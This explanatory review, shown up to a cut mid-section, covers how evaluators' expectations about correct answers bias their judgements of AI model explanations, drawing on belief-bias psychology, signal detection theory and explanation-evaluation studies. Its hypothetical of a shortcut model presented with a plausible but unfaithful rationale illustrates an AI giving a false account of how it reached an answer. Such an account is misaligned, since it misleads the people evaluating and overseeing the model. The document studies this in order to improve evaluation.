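# How evaluators' expectations about correct answers distort judgements of model explanations

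## What evaluators judge and how their expectations enter

An explanation of an AI model is anything offered as the reason for the model's output, such as highlighted words in a text, a heatmap over an image, a written rationale, or a description of what some internal part of the model does. Developers and auditors ask evaluators, who may be people or other AI systems, to judge how good these explanations are. Evaluators usually know the task and often know the right answer, and they can judge the explanation by that knowledge instead of by what the explanation shows. Psychologists have studied the same tendency in human reasoning since the 1920s, mostly under the name "belief bias".

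In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) trained a language model to answer questions about a short passage by taking the last word of the question and returning the place where it first appears in the passage. This rule involves no understanding of the passage, yet it gave the correct answer to about 15% of their questions. Suppose the model is asked "Which river is longer, the Rhine or the Danube?" and given a passage about both rivers. It returns "Danube", and an explanation method highlights "Danube" in the question and in the passage. A reader who knows that the Danube is longer sees the right answer and a clearly relevant word highlighted, and so approves of the explanation. If the question had ended with "Rhine", the same rule would have produced a wrong answer, and the same sort of highlighting would have looked foolish.

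### Four tasks

The reader in this example was rating an explanation, that is, saying how good, convincing or helpful it is. Expectations affect a rating directly, because readers who know the answer usually have their own reason for it and can score the explanation by how closely it resembles that reason.

In forward prediction, evaluators see an input, with or without an explanation, and predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed the task in 2017, arguing that a person who can simulate a model understands why it predicts as it does. But a good model mostly outputs the right answer, so an evaluator who ignores every explanation and answers every question correctly will score 75% on a model that is right 75% of the time. The same evaluator would score about 15% on the last-word model.

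Researchers also show evaluators explanations from two models and ask which model will perform better on new material. The evaluator can pick the model whose highlighted words look more like the words a person would use. This shortcut works well when one model is sensible and the other absurd. González and colleagues, who tested both forward prediction and model choice, argue that it can fail when both models look more or less sensible.

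To find an error, the evaluator reads an answer with its explanation and decides whether to accept the answer. Evaluators who already know the right answer can do this without reading the explanation, but others must rely mostly on the explanation. If it argues persuasively for a wrong answer, it may leave them worse off than no explanation would.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to the evaluator, whether or not it is faithful. For example, the last-word model could come with a written rationale saying that the Danube is longer because the passage gives its length as 2,850 km and the Rhine's as 1,230 km. This rationale would be plausible, but it would be a false account of how that model produced its answer.

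An evaluator who rates an explanation has only the input, the output, the explanation and some prior knowledge. Two models might answer "Danube" to a question about the lengths of two rivers and give the same rationale, though one compared the lengths and the other copied the last word of the question. The rationale is faithful only for the first model, but even a careful evaluator has no ground for rating the two differently, because the material is identical. A high rating therefore establishes that an explanation is plausible. Judging whether it is faithful takes evidence about the model itself, such as whether the answer changes when someone swaps the order of the rivers in the question.

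Low ratings are no more reliable as a guide to faithfulness. A model may depend on words that no person would think important, and an accurate explanation will then look strange. In one comparison by González and colleagues, participants called the highlighted words irrelevant in half of their comments on one explanation method, and the researchers leave open whether those highlights were the more faithful ones.

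### Belief bias and its relatives

Belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. Most later work builds on an experiment in Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Evans and colleagues wrote syllogisms in which validity and believability varied independently. The premises "no cigarettes are inexpensive" and "some addictive things are inexpensive" imply the believable conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes. If "cigarettes" and "addictive things" are swapped in the premises, the same believable conclusion no longer follows. Two other versions had the unbelievable conclusion that some cigarettes are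 not addictive, which followed from the premises in one version but not in the other.

In the first experiment, 24 students each judged four such arguments, set in short passages written like current affairs articles. The instructions told them to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer yes only if the conclusion necessarily followed. Two more experiments used modified versions of this design. The table gives the percentage of arguments that participants accepted as valid.

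| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 people) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 (64 people) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 (32 people) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

The two 92s in the first row are the closest parallel to what the reader of the Danube explanation faces. Participants accepted believable conclusions equally often whether the support was good or bad. Logic still affected their judgements, since they accepted far more valid than invalid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable. The effect of belief persisted when one group in the second experiment saw the bare premises without the passage, and when the instructions in the third experiment stressed that participants should answer yes if, and only if, the conclusion followed.

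Evans and colleagues also recorded what participants said about their decisions. Over the three experiments, 68% of those who accepted a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion mentioned both premises, compared with 19% of those who rejected it. Participants who thought aloud and mentioned only the conclusion accepted 73% of the invalid but believable arguments, while those who worked from premises to conclusion accepted 54%. Participants chose these strategies themselves, so the difference does not prove that reading the premises first would help everyone. The researchers concluded that the spoken reasons were partly a record of the reasoning and partly rationalisation after the fact, so people's explanations of their own reasoning can be plausible without being faithful to it.

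The 1983 study gives only weak support for selective scrutiny, the idea that people accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree, although this idea fits the Danube reader. Participants stopped at the conclusion on 43% of believable problems and 38% of unbelievable ones, a difference much too small to explain the acceptance rates. Evans and colleagues thought it more likely that people misjudged what "necessarily follows" requires, or that the study's believable conclusions were more strongly believed than its unbelievable ones were disbelieved.

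Three related biases can affect the same evaluator. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a hypothesis and neglect evidence against it. An evaluator who already thinks a model is sound would search the explanation for sensible words and overlook the odd ones.

Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable once a person knows it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events and told some of them the ending. Those people rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as though they did not know it. An evaluator who knows the gold answer (the answer a dataset or expert treats as correct) may likewise feel that the explanation leads inevitably to that answer.

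The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when judging what someone less informed would think. An expert asked whether an explanation would help a newcomer may silently fill in its missing steps and call it clear.

Expectations can distort AI evaluators' judgements too. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) describes a tendency in language models to judge arguments by their content.

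### Discriminability and the decision criterion

Signal detection theory, a statistical model of yes-or-no decisions, separates two things that acceptance rates combine. Discriminability (d′) is how well an evaluator tells good items from bad ones. The decision criterion (c) is how much evidence the evaluator requires before accepting an item.

The theory supposes that every item produces some impression of strength. Impressions vary, but good items are stronger on average, and in the simplest version both kinds follow bell curves of equal width. The evaluator accepts whatever exceeds a threshold. Let H be the hit rate, the share of good items accepted, and F the false alarm rate, the share of bad items accepted. Let z be the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

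d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their width. The second, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres. An evaluator accepts items readily when c is negative and reluctantly when it is positive. For syllogisms, the good items are the valid ones. In a study of explanations, they could be the faithful ones, if the researchers know which those are.

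Subtracting F from H can mislead, because the gap changes even when only the threshold shifts. With d′ fixed at 0.9 and c at 0, an evaluator accepts 67% of good items and 33% of bad ones, a gap of about 35 points. If c falls to −0.7, the evaluator accepts 87% of good items and 60% of bad ones, a gap of about 28 points. The evaluator has only become more lenient, but the smaller gap makes them seem worse at telling good items from bad.

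### Does belief impair reasoning or only lower the bar?

For nearly three decades, most theories of belief bias relied on this kind of subtraction and held that people reason better about unbelievable conclusions. In 2010 Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued that this difference was an artefact. *The neural correlates of belief bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) gives typical figures from that work. Participants accepted 86% of valid and 61% of invalid arguments when the conclusions were believable, and 68% and 32% when they were unbelievable. The gaps are 25 and 36 points. The formulas give a d′ of 0.80 and a c of −0.68 for believable conclusions, and a d′ of 0.94 and a c of 0 for unbelievable ones. Dube and colleagues also collected confidence ratings, which allow a fuller comparison, and concluded that discriminability did not differ and that a believable conclusion only makes people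 readier to say "valid".

In the same data, accuracy was 77% where logic and belief agreed and 54% where they conflicted. Rotello and Heit point out that this difference equals the overall acceptance rate for believable conclusions minus the rate for unbelievable ones. It therefore measures how much more willing people are to accept believable conclusions, and would appear even if belief did not affect their reasoning. If an audit found evaluators less accurate whenever a bad explanation accompanied a right answer, the result would be ambiguous in the same way unless the audit reported hits and false alarms separately.

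The original finding still holds when the formula is changed. Applied to the 1983 acceptance rates, the new formula gives a d′ of 0 for believable and 1.3 for unbelievable conclusions in the first experiment, 0.67 and 1.43 in the second, and 0.90 and 1.63 in the third. These values come from answers pooled across people, which distorts d′. In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) give an example of two people who both have a d′ of 1 but differ in leniency, where combining their answers lowers the apparent d′ to 0.76. If people vary more in leniency under one condition than another, pooling can create a difference in discriminability or hide one.

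Karl Christoph Klauer and David Kellen raised another objection in their 2011 reply to Dube and colleagues: the threshold might stay put while a believable conclusion makes every argument, valid or invalid, feel stronger. In the standard model, moving both bell curves up produces the same data as moving the threshold down. To separate the two possibilities, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, gave believable conclusions to one group of students and unbelievable conclusions to another. If believability changed only felt strength, they reasoned, each group would set its threshold to suit the arguments it saw, and the bias should vanish. The bias persisted. The believable group accepted 82% of valid and 58% of invalid arguments, compared with 75% and 34% in the unbelievable group. A model that held discriminability equal across the groups fitted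 the data as well as one that let it vary, but a model with equal thresholds fitted much worse.

That is decent evidence that the threshold moves, but people might bring a fixed standard of strength into the laboratory from everyday life. If so, the groups would not adjust as the argument requires. The finding of equal discriminability also depends on the fitted model, since applying the simple formula to the pooled rates gives 0.71 for the believable group and 1.09 for the unbelievable one.

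The largest body of evidence is a meta-analysis by Trippas and colleagues, which covers 22 studies and 993 people and allows for differences between individuals, arguments and studies. Estimated discriminability was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. The data favoured no difference by a factor of about seven, so Dube and colleagues appear to have been right on average.

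The average hides a difference between more and less reflective participants. In one of the studies, 182 participants had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems whose obvious answers are wrong. Those who solved at least one had a d′ of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. Those who solved none had a d′ of 0.49 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.55 for believable ones. Believability seems to reduce discriminability in the group that discriminates better, perhaps because its members put their analytical effort into conclusions that look wrong. This is one study, but expert evaluators of AI models probably resemble its more reflective group.

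How to handle the bias depends on which side of the dispute is right. If expectations only make evaluators more lenient, evaluators can still rank explanations of the same answer correctly, and a researcher can limit comparisons to those explanations or correct for the leniency afterwards. If expectations make evaluators worse at telling good explanations from bad ones, the judgements contain less information, and no later adjustment will restore it. Either way, a model that is usually right will receive inflated ratings for its explanations.

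### Two directions of influence

An explanation can also change what the evaluator believes about the answer. *Towards Human-centered Natural Language Processing* (González, 2021) reports an experiment in which people read or heard a question-answering system's explanation and then decided whether to trust its answer. They were better at recognising correct answers when they got explanations than when they saw only the system's confidence, but only some kinds of explanation also reduced how often wrong answers misled them. When hits rise and false alarms don't fall, people may only have become more willing to accept any answer.

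The two directions of influence call for different experiments, and a simple correlation cannot distinguish them. If evaluators who accept an answer also praise its explanation, the answer may have made the explanation seem better, or the explanation may have persuaded them to accept the answer. Comparing ratings of explanations for right and wrong answers does not settle the matter either, because the explanations also differ, and those for right answers may really be better.

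The cleanest way to test whether evaluators' beliefs about the answer change their view of an explanation is to hold the explanation fixed and vary only what they know. Every evaluator sees the same input, model output and explanation, but only a randomly chosen group also learns the gold answer. Any systematic difference between the groups' judgements must then come from that knowledge. Medicine and forensic science use a similar safeguard, called blinding, which withholds information from the people making judgements.

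Even the syllogism experiments fall short of this standard, because making a conclusion unbelievable means changing the words of the argument. A reviewer pointed out to Evans and colleagues that a valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise, which readers might notice. Stephens and colleagues reduced this problem by putting nonsense words such as "krabbers" into the premises, but using the same explanation in every condition removes it.

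For the test to work, the questions must be ones that evaluators cannot answer unaided, or the uninformed group may already know the answers. The set should also include both faithful and unfaithful explanations, identified from how the researchers built the models, as with the last-word rule, so that each group yields a hit rate and a false alarm rate. Without these conditions, a rise in ratings is hard to interpret. If models with sound reasoning are right more often, knowing that an answer is right can be a legitimate reason to rate the reasoning somewhat higher. An expert who knows the answer may also catch a false step that others miss. Knowledge of the answer could therefore raise d′, lower it, or shift c without changing d′.

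## Predicting and comparing models when the task is known or hidden

Forward prediction, a test of explanations that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), is scored objectively, by whether each prediction matches the model's output. But the score alone is not enough to tell whether participants understood the model or simply gave the right answer to the task.

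### The belief-only baseline

Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative and is right with probability m. An evaluator who is right with probability a ignores the explanation and gives their own answer as the prediction. If the two make their errors independently, the prediction matches the model's output when both are right or both are wrong:

match rate = am + (1 − a)(1 − m)

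With a = 0.95 and m = 0.9, the rate is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86, so the evaluator predicts 86% of the outputs while knowing nothing about the model. With m = 0.5, the rate is 0.50 for any value of a, which is no better than tossing a coin. In a task with more than two answers, the second term is smaller because the evaluator and the model can give different wrong answers.

Adding a comparison group that sees no explanations solves only part of the problem. If that group already scores 86%, a perfect explanation can add only 14 points. An explanation can also raise the score by helping people do the task. For example, if hurried participants judge 80% of the reviews correctly, their match rate is 0.74 when m = 0.9. Highlighting a few emotional words might help them judge 95% correctly, which would raise the match rate to 0.86 even if those words had no influence on the model. If the model were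 right half the time, the same help would not change the match rate.

The evaluator's errors and the model's are often not independent, since a sarcastic review, for example, may mislead both. Let a₁ be the evaluator's accuracy on items the model gets right, and a₀ their accuracy on items it gets wrong. The match rate is then ma₁ + (1 − m)(1 − a₀). If the model is right on half the items (m = 0.5), a₁ is 0.95 and a₀ is 0.70, the evaluator scores 0.625 just by predicting that the model will give the answers they believe are correct. A score somewhat above 0.5 on such items therefore doesn't show that the evaluator understands the model.

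### Balancing right and wrong outputs

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed their test so that giving the true answer would not help participants. They chose items on which the model was right half the time and checked that participants understood this. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

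In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new items. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new items again. The new items never came with explanations, because an explanation often reveals the output. In a separate counterfactual test, participants saw an input and the model's output, then predicted its output for an edited version of that input. In the second round, they also saw explanations, but only for the original input.

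One of the five explanation methods was LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a form of feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. For a text, LIME makes many copies with some words missing and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original, and uses each word's weight as its score.

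Before seeing explanations, participants predicted 63% of outputs correctly for the reviews and 71% for the personal records, across both kinds of test. These rates are above the 50% that beliefs about the correct answers should give on their own, so participants had learned something from the examples or shared some of the model's errors. LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points (±9) for the personal records but by 1 point (±10) for the reviews. Prototype explanations, which show a similar case that the model treats as typical, raised it by 10 points (±9) in the counterfactual test. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, grouping the same responses once by type of data and once by type of test, and only the 11-point and 10-point gains reached the usual threshold for significance. Chance alone would produce about one in 20, so both gains need replication.

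González and colleagues raise several objections to this protocol. They argue that people who know a task will fall back on their own beliefs even after training, especially when the model is good. They also think 16 explained examples are too few to learn from if the explanations then disappear, and some of Hase and Bansal's participants did say they struggled to remember what they had learned. Finally, everyone made predictions first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

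Balancing the items answers much of the objection about belief. Participants who fall back on their own answers will score about 50% with or without an explanation, so belief can hide an explanation's benefit but is unlikely to create a false one. Practice would make explanations look better than they are, so it doesn't explain well why most gains were near zero. The difficulty of learning from 16 examples is a more plausible reason, and the wide margins of error are consistent with it.

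### Hiding the task

González and Søgaard (2020), in *The Reverse Turing Test for Evaluating Interpretability Methods on Unknown Tasks*, tried to remove the influence of participants' beliefs by not telling them what task the model was doing. Their method reverses the Turing test, in which a machine tries to imitate a person, by having a person try to imitate a machine. A chapter of González's 2021 thesis gives the full results.

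The 30 participants had at least an undergraduate education and some knowledge of computer science. They knew what the model was judging in two of the five tasks. In one it judged whether a film review was positive, and in the other whether a tweet contained hate speech. For the other three, they saw sentences and the model's labels but no hint of what the labels meant. One model sorted sentences into six bands by length, another identified the tense of the main verb, and a third identified whether the subject was singular or plural.

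In each session, participants worked through 25 training items, guessing the model's output and then seeing it. They then predicted the output for 15 test items without feedback. In LIME sessions, the three most influential words in each training and test item were highlighted in grey, so that the colour would not indicate which label a word favoured. The items shown with LIME varied between groups, so easy items did not always fall in the same condition.

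The table shows how often participants correctly predicted the model's output, how often those predictions matched the gold answer, and how long the 15 test items took. In each cell, the figure without LIME comes first.

| Task | Matched the model | Matched the gold answer | Time (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (known) | 0.557 → 0.694 | 0.767 → 0.794 | 3:00 → 1:50 |
| Hate speech (known) | 0.562 → 0.715 | 0.706 → 0.609 | 2:18 → 1:10 |
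| Sentence length (hidden) | 0.470 → 0.310 | 0.612 → 0.360 | 5:32 → 8:15 |
| Subject number (hidden) | 0.500 → 0.430 | 0.397 → 0.491 | 9:43 → 8:50 |
| Tense (hidden) | 0.542 → 0.581 | 0.449 → 0.500 | 7:02 → 4:51 |

LIME significantly improved both accuracy and speed on the known tasks. On subject number and tense, it made no significant difference to either. On sentence length, it significantly reduced accuracy, as the researchers had expected, because LIME can only assign scores to words and so cannot express a rule about how many words there are. Participants without LIME had partly worked out the rule, since their accuracy was above the 0.17 or so expected from guessing randomly among six bands. The highlighted words seem to have distracted participants with LIME from the rule.

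González and Søgaard conclude that tests on known tasks are biased, and that LIME may help only people who already have roughly correct beliefs about the task. They point out that participants on the hate-speech task agreed with the gold answer more often than the model did (0.706 against 0.573), although they were told to predict the model's answers. On subject number and tense, participants agreed with the gold answer about half the time or less, while the models were right more than 90% of the time.

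### Where LIME's gain came from

These figures show that participants brought knowledge to the known tasks. The experiment cannot show whether that knowledge produced LIME's gain, because the known and hidden tasks differed in more than whether participants were told what they were. Judging a review's tone from three words may be easier than working out a grammatical rule from them, even for someone who knows what the labels mean. A direct test would give two groups the same task and tell only one group what it is.

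The balance of the test items is also evidence that belief is not the whole explanation. González reports balancing right and wrong model outputs, as Hase and Bansal had done. If right and wrong outputs were equally common in the test items, participants who followed only their beliefs would score about 0.5 with or without LIME. Participants scored 0.557 and 0.562 without LIME, close to 0.5, but 0.694 and 0.715 with LIME, well above it.

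Because exactly half the outputs were wrong, the table's two accuracy columns are enough to calculate a₁ and a₀. For film reviews, LIME raised participants' agreement with the model from 82% to 99% on items the model got right, and from 29% to 40% on items it got wrong. For hate speech, agreement rose from 77% to 82% on right outputs and from 36% to 61% on wrong ones. So on the hate-speech task LIME mostly helped participants foresee the model's mistakes, and they gave the gold answer less often as a result. People who relied only on their own beliefs would not show this pattern.

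Participants more likely used their knowledge of the task to interpret the highlighting. If LIME highlights the word "dull" in a favourable review, a reader can guess that the model predicted "negative", but only if they know what the labels mean. This fits the researchers' suggestion that LIME needs correct beliefs to work, though it would make those beliefs a legitimate aid as well as a source of bias. People who use explanations in practice normally know what the model is for, so a test that hides the task may underestimate how much the explanations would help them.

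The sample was also small. If the 1,200 test predictions were divided evenly among the five tasks and two conditions, each accuracy figure is based on about 120 predictions, and the difference between two of them has a margin of error of about 13 points. The 4-point gain on tense is therefore compatible with a true gain as large as those on the known tasks. A third condition used random highlighting, which would have shown whether even uninformative highlighting changes how people answer, but the chapter doesn't report its results.

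A preliminary test of whether training helps provides even weaker evidence. One participant predicted outputs on the two known tasks, first without training and then with it, and accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.55 on one task and from 0.37 to 0.53 on the other. The researchers used only items the model got wrong in both training and testing, so the participant could have improved just by learning to answer the opposite of what they believed.

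### A model that departs from belief

González and colleagues (2021) kept the task known and changed the model. They compared the last-word model with an ordinary question-answering model that was right on about 75% of the questions. Some passages also contained distractor sentences, which tend to mislead models but not people. If participants rely on their own beliefs, they should do badly whenever the model's answers differ from theirs.

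The study compared two kinds of feature attribution. The gradient of the output with respect to a word measures how much the output would change if the numbers representing that word changed slightly. Plain gradients use this value at the actual input. They can miss an important word if the output has levelled off, so that a small change no longer has any effect. Integrated gradients deal with this by adding up gradients along a path from a neutral reference input x′ to the actual input x. For a model F, the score of feature i is:

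(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

The 123 participants, recruited online, each answered about 35 questions. For each one, they read the question and a passage, marked the words they expected the model to give as its answer, and then saw its actual answer. The explanation groups also saw the ten highest-scoring words highlighted. The researchers noticed that accuracy with explanations rose after about 15 questions, so they treated each person's first 15 as practice and left them out of the main results. An appendix gives the scores for all questions. The table shows the share of predictions that matched the model's answer.

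| Model and passages | No explanation | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients | Integrated, all questions | Plain, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary model, distractors | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Last-word model | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Last-word model, distractors | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.63 |

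Without explanations, participants never worked out the last-word rule, even though they saw the model's answer after every question. They gave the correct answer 48% of the time and the model's answer 16% of the time. Both kinds of explanation helped a lot.

The main finding is that integrated gradients did better than plain gradients with the ordinary model but worse with the last-word model. A researcher who tested only the ordinary model would have recommended integrated gradients. González and colleagues take this as evidence that the usual test, which uses a model that mostly agrees with people, can lead researchers to choose the wrong method.

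The reversal is fragile, however. When the analysis includes the first 15 questions, plain gradients lead in all four rows. The researchers chose the cut-off after looking at how accuracy changed. They report a significant difference between the methods for the last-word model, but not for the ordinary model, where integrated gradients led by 5 points. The distractors also made the ordinary model's answers differ from what people believed, but they did not reverse the ranking.

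The two sets of scores suggest that one method takes longer to learn than the other. If every participant answered 35 questions and each answer counted equally, those who saw integrated gradients for the last-word model matched about 2% of its first 15 answers and 58% of the rest. The figures for plain gradients were about 57% and 69%. González and colleagues also concluded that integrated gradients took longer to learn. The better method for predicting the model may therefore depend on how much practice people get, as well as on whether the model shares their beliefs.

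### Did the highlighting give away the answer?

Participants might have scored well by picking out highlighted words without learning how the model chose its answers. The ten highlighted words were the ones that most influenced where the model's answer started and ended, and they could easily include the answer itself. The last-word model's answer is a single word, so a participant who saw that word highlighted in both the question and the passage could mark it without noticing that the answer was always the last word of the question.

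González and colleagues recognised that highlighting could leak the model's answer, but argued that limiting it to ten words controlled the problem. That limit does little when the answer is only a word or two long, and the results suggest that participants followed the highlighting whether the answer it marked was right or wrong. With the ordinary model, the share who gave the correct answer rose from 46% without explanations to 88% with integrated gradients. With the last-word model, it fell from 48% to 22% with integrated gradients and to 6% with plain gradients. Leakage might explain the reversal, if plain gradients marked the last-word model's answer more clearly and integrated gradients made it harder to pick out from other words.

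Participants may still have grasped the rule and used the highlighting to confirm it. A simple check would be to write a program that always picks the highest-scoring word in the passage. If it predicted the model's output as well as people did, the test would provide no evidence of understanding. Another check is to remove the explanations from the test items, as Hase and Bansal did, and see how much of the gain remains.

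Comparing two studies gives a rough idea of how much it matters whether people see explanations on the test items. For film reviews, LIME added 14 points in the Reverse Turing Test, which showed them, and 1 point in Hase and Bansal's study, which did not. Both studies balanced right and wrong outputs. But the margins of error are wide and overlap, and Hase and Bansal's figure includes the counterfactual test, so the contrast is only suggestive.

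*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) avoided leakage and used a task on which people have few useful beliefs, distinguishing genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People do this with about 60% accuracy, and the models did it with almost 90%. In both training and test, the 173 participants guessed the model's output before seeing any explanation. During training, they could then edit the review and watch the output and the highlighting change.

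Explanations made no difference to participants' predictions. For the more complex model, they predicted 57.1% of outputs correctly with no explanations, 56.4% with LIME and 56.6% with integrated gradients. The belief-only formula gives 58% for an evaluator who is right 60% of the time and a model that is right 90% of the time. Participants seem to have learned almost nothing they could use to predict the model, even though they tried an average of 7.5 edits on each review.

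Some participants had still learned something about the model, which showed when the researchers asked them to edit reviews so that the model would change its output. One group had seen highlighting and lists of telltale words taken from a simpler model trained to imitate the complex one. In the test phase, without this help, they changed the output for 32% of reviews, compared with 12% for participants who had never had explanations. Yet the same group matched only 55.7% of outputs in forward prediction. A forward-prediction score can therefore understate as well as overstate what someone knows about a model, because they may know several things that influence its output without being able to combine them into a correct prediction.

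### Choosing the better model

In the second experiment by González and colleagues, participants saw the same question and passage twice, with highlighting from a different model each time, and chose the model they thought would perform better in general use. One comparison paired the ordinary model with the last-word model. The other paired it with a smaller question-answering model that scored about 20 points lower on a standard measure of accuracy but still gave mostly sensible answers. Each of the 48 participants judged 30 pairs, with about 12 people for each combination of comparison and explanation method.

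| Weaker model | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Last-word model | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Smaller question-answering model | 0.52 | 0.85 |

Both methods let people spot the last-word model, and the difference between 0.95 and 0.89 was not significant. When the bad model was less obvious, people who saw integrated gradients did no better than chance, while those who saw plain gradients chose correctly 85% of the time, a highly significant difference. An explanation method can evidently help people with an easy comparison but not with a harder one that is closer to the choices developers face.

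The researchers think that the harder comparison made people analyse the explanations, but participants' comments suggest a simpler reason why plain gradients succeeded. About half of the comments on that method in the harder comparison were general remarks on correctness, such as that one model had not highlighted the right answer. These participants were probably reading off each model's answer and checking it against their own, which the experiment was meant to prevent. If so, the score of 0.85 depended on belief as much as the scores in the easy comparison did, and integrated gradients failed because they made the answers harder to see.

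Checking a model's answers is a sensible way to choose one, but it makes the explanation unnecessary. A control group that saw only the two models' answers would show whether the highlighting adds anything. The groups were also small, with about 12 people in each. González and colleagues averaged the choices for each question before testing for significance, and they observed that participants mostly stuck to one way of describing the models. A few people who consistently preferred the busier or the tidier highlighting could therefore have moved the result considerably.

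### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Unbalanced tests are still in use. For a forward-prediction test in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), the researchers chose items that the models got right 80–90% of the time, so a participant who always predicted the correct answer would score 80–90%. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends comparing people's predictions with a baseline without explanations. That comparison is necessary, but unless the items are balanced, it cannot show whether the explanations helped people do the task or understand the model.

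*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeats and extends *ConSim* (2025), which uses language models as the evaluators in forward prediction. The AI evaluator receives a description of the task and examples of the model's outputs, with or without explanations, then predicts the model's outputs for new items. The model was right on half of these items, so an evaluator that always gave the gold answer would score 0.5. Yet AI evaluators scored above 0.7 on several datasets when they were given only the task and the names of the classes. To reach 0.7, they had to predict at least 40% of the model's errors. Balancing the model's correct and incorrect answers therefore gives less protection against high scores from task knowledge alone when the evaluators are AIs, because their mistakes can resemble the model's.

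Explanations added little to these scores. In one task, the model sorted short biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method explained the class "dentist" with terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed "Ph.D." and "Professor" as signs against it. Evaluators scored 0.712 on average with either method. Explanations helped most on tasks with classes that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where evaluators could not easily find the right answer themselves. Telling evaluators explicitly to simulate the model generally lowered their scores.

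Poché and colleagues also ran the comparison that the Reverse Turing Test lacked, using the same tasks with the class names visible and hidden. When they replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", every real explanation method lost to one they had designed to be uninformative about the model. It only linked each label to its original class name, such as "surgeon", but this helped most because hiding the names had turned the test into working out what the labels meant. Participants in the Reverse Turing Test had a similar problem on the hidden tasks, and three grey words gave them little help with it. However, Poché and colleagues' AI evaluators were fairly small models working without step-by-step reasoning, and larger ones may make better use of explanations.

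Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether the language model GPT-4's explanations of its own answers helped people predict its other answers. Their 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a related question, first without the explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference of 14 predictions in 700, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction after reading a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that it would call police work dangerous.

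AI evaluators gained much more from the same kinds of explanation than people did. Accuracy rose by about 31 points for the weaker of two AI evaluators and by 15 points for the stronger one, which had less room to improve. On the questions that people also answered, the AI evaluator made the same prediction as the person about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An explanation that helps an AI evaluator predict a model may therefore not help a person much, so developers who want to know whether people understand a model still have to test people.

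## Rating explanations and spotting errors when the verdict looks right

In forward prediction, evaluators commit to a guess about the model's output before they see it. People who rate an explanation or check it for errors usually see the verdict (the model's final answer or decision) along with the reasoning, so they can compare the verdict with their own opinion before they examine any of the steps.

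### Filling in the gaps

Suppose a model describes a photograph of a man wheeling a bicycle away from a rack. It writes that the man is taking the bicycle, that someone has cut the lock, and that his behaviour is therefore wrong. If the explanation left out the lock, the argument would fail, because the man may own the bicycle. A reader who already thinks he is a thief may not notice the gap. They see that the verdict matches their own, assume the model reached it by the same reasoning, and supply the missing premise without realising that it came from them. A reader who thinks the man owns the bicycle is more likely to ask how the model reached its verdict, because they have no such premise to supply.

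Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. People use them all the time, and most are harmless because the missing premise is obvious, such as that stealing is wrong. But someone evaluating a model's explanation may supply the missing premise themselves and credit the model with a step it never took.

Contradictions and invented details are visible in an explanation, but missing steps are not. If readers fill gaps from their own knowledge, they should miss omissions more often than other errors. If they instead stop reading because they agree with the verdict, they should miss all kinds of error about equally often.

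### Planted errors in moral reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?*, which they have since revised, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors of each kind in written reasoning. They used 400 scenarios, each with an image, a short description and a label marking the conduct as morally acceptable or not. They prepared two versions of each scenario, one with a verdict that matched the label and one with the opposite verdict. A language model wrote the reasoning step by step, and two annotators checked that it contained no errors.

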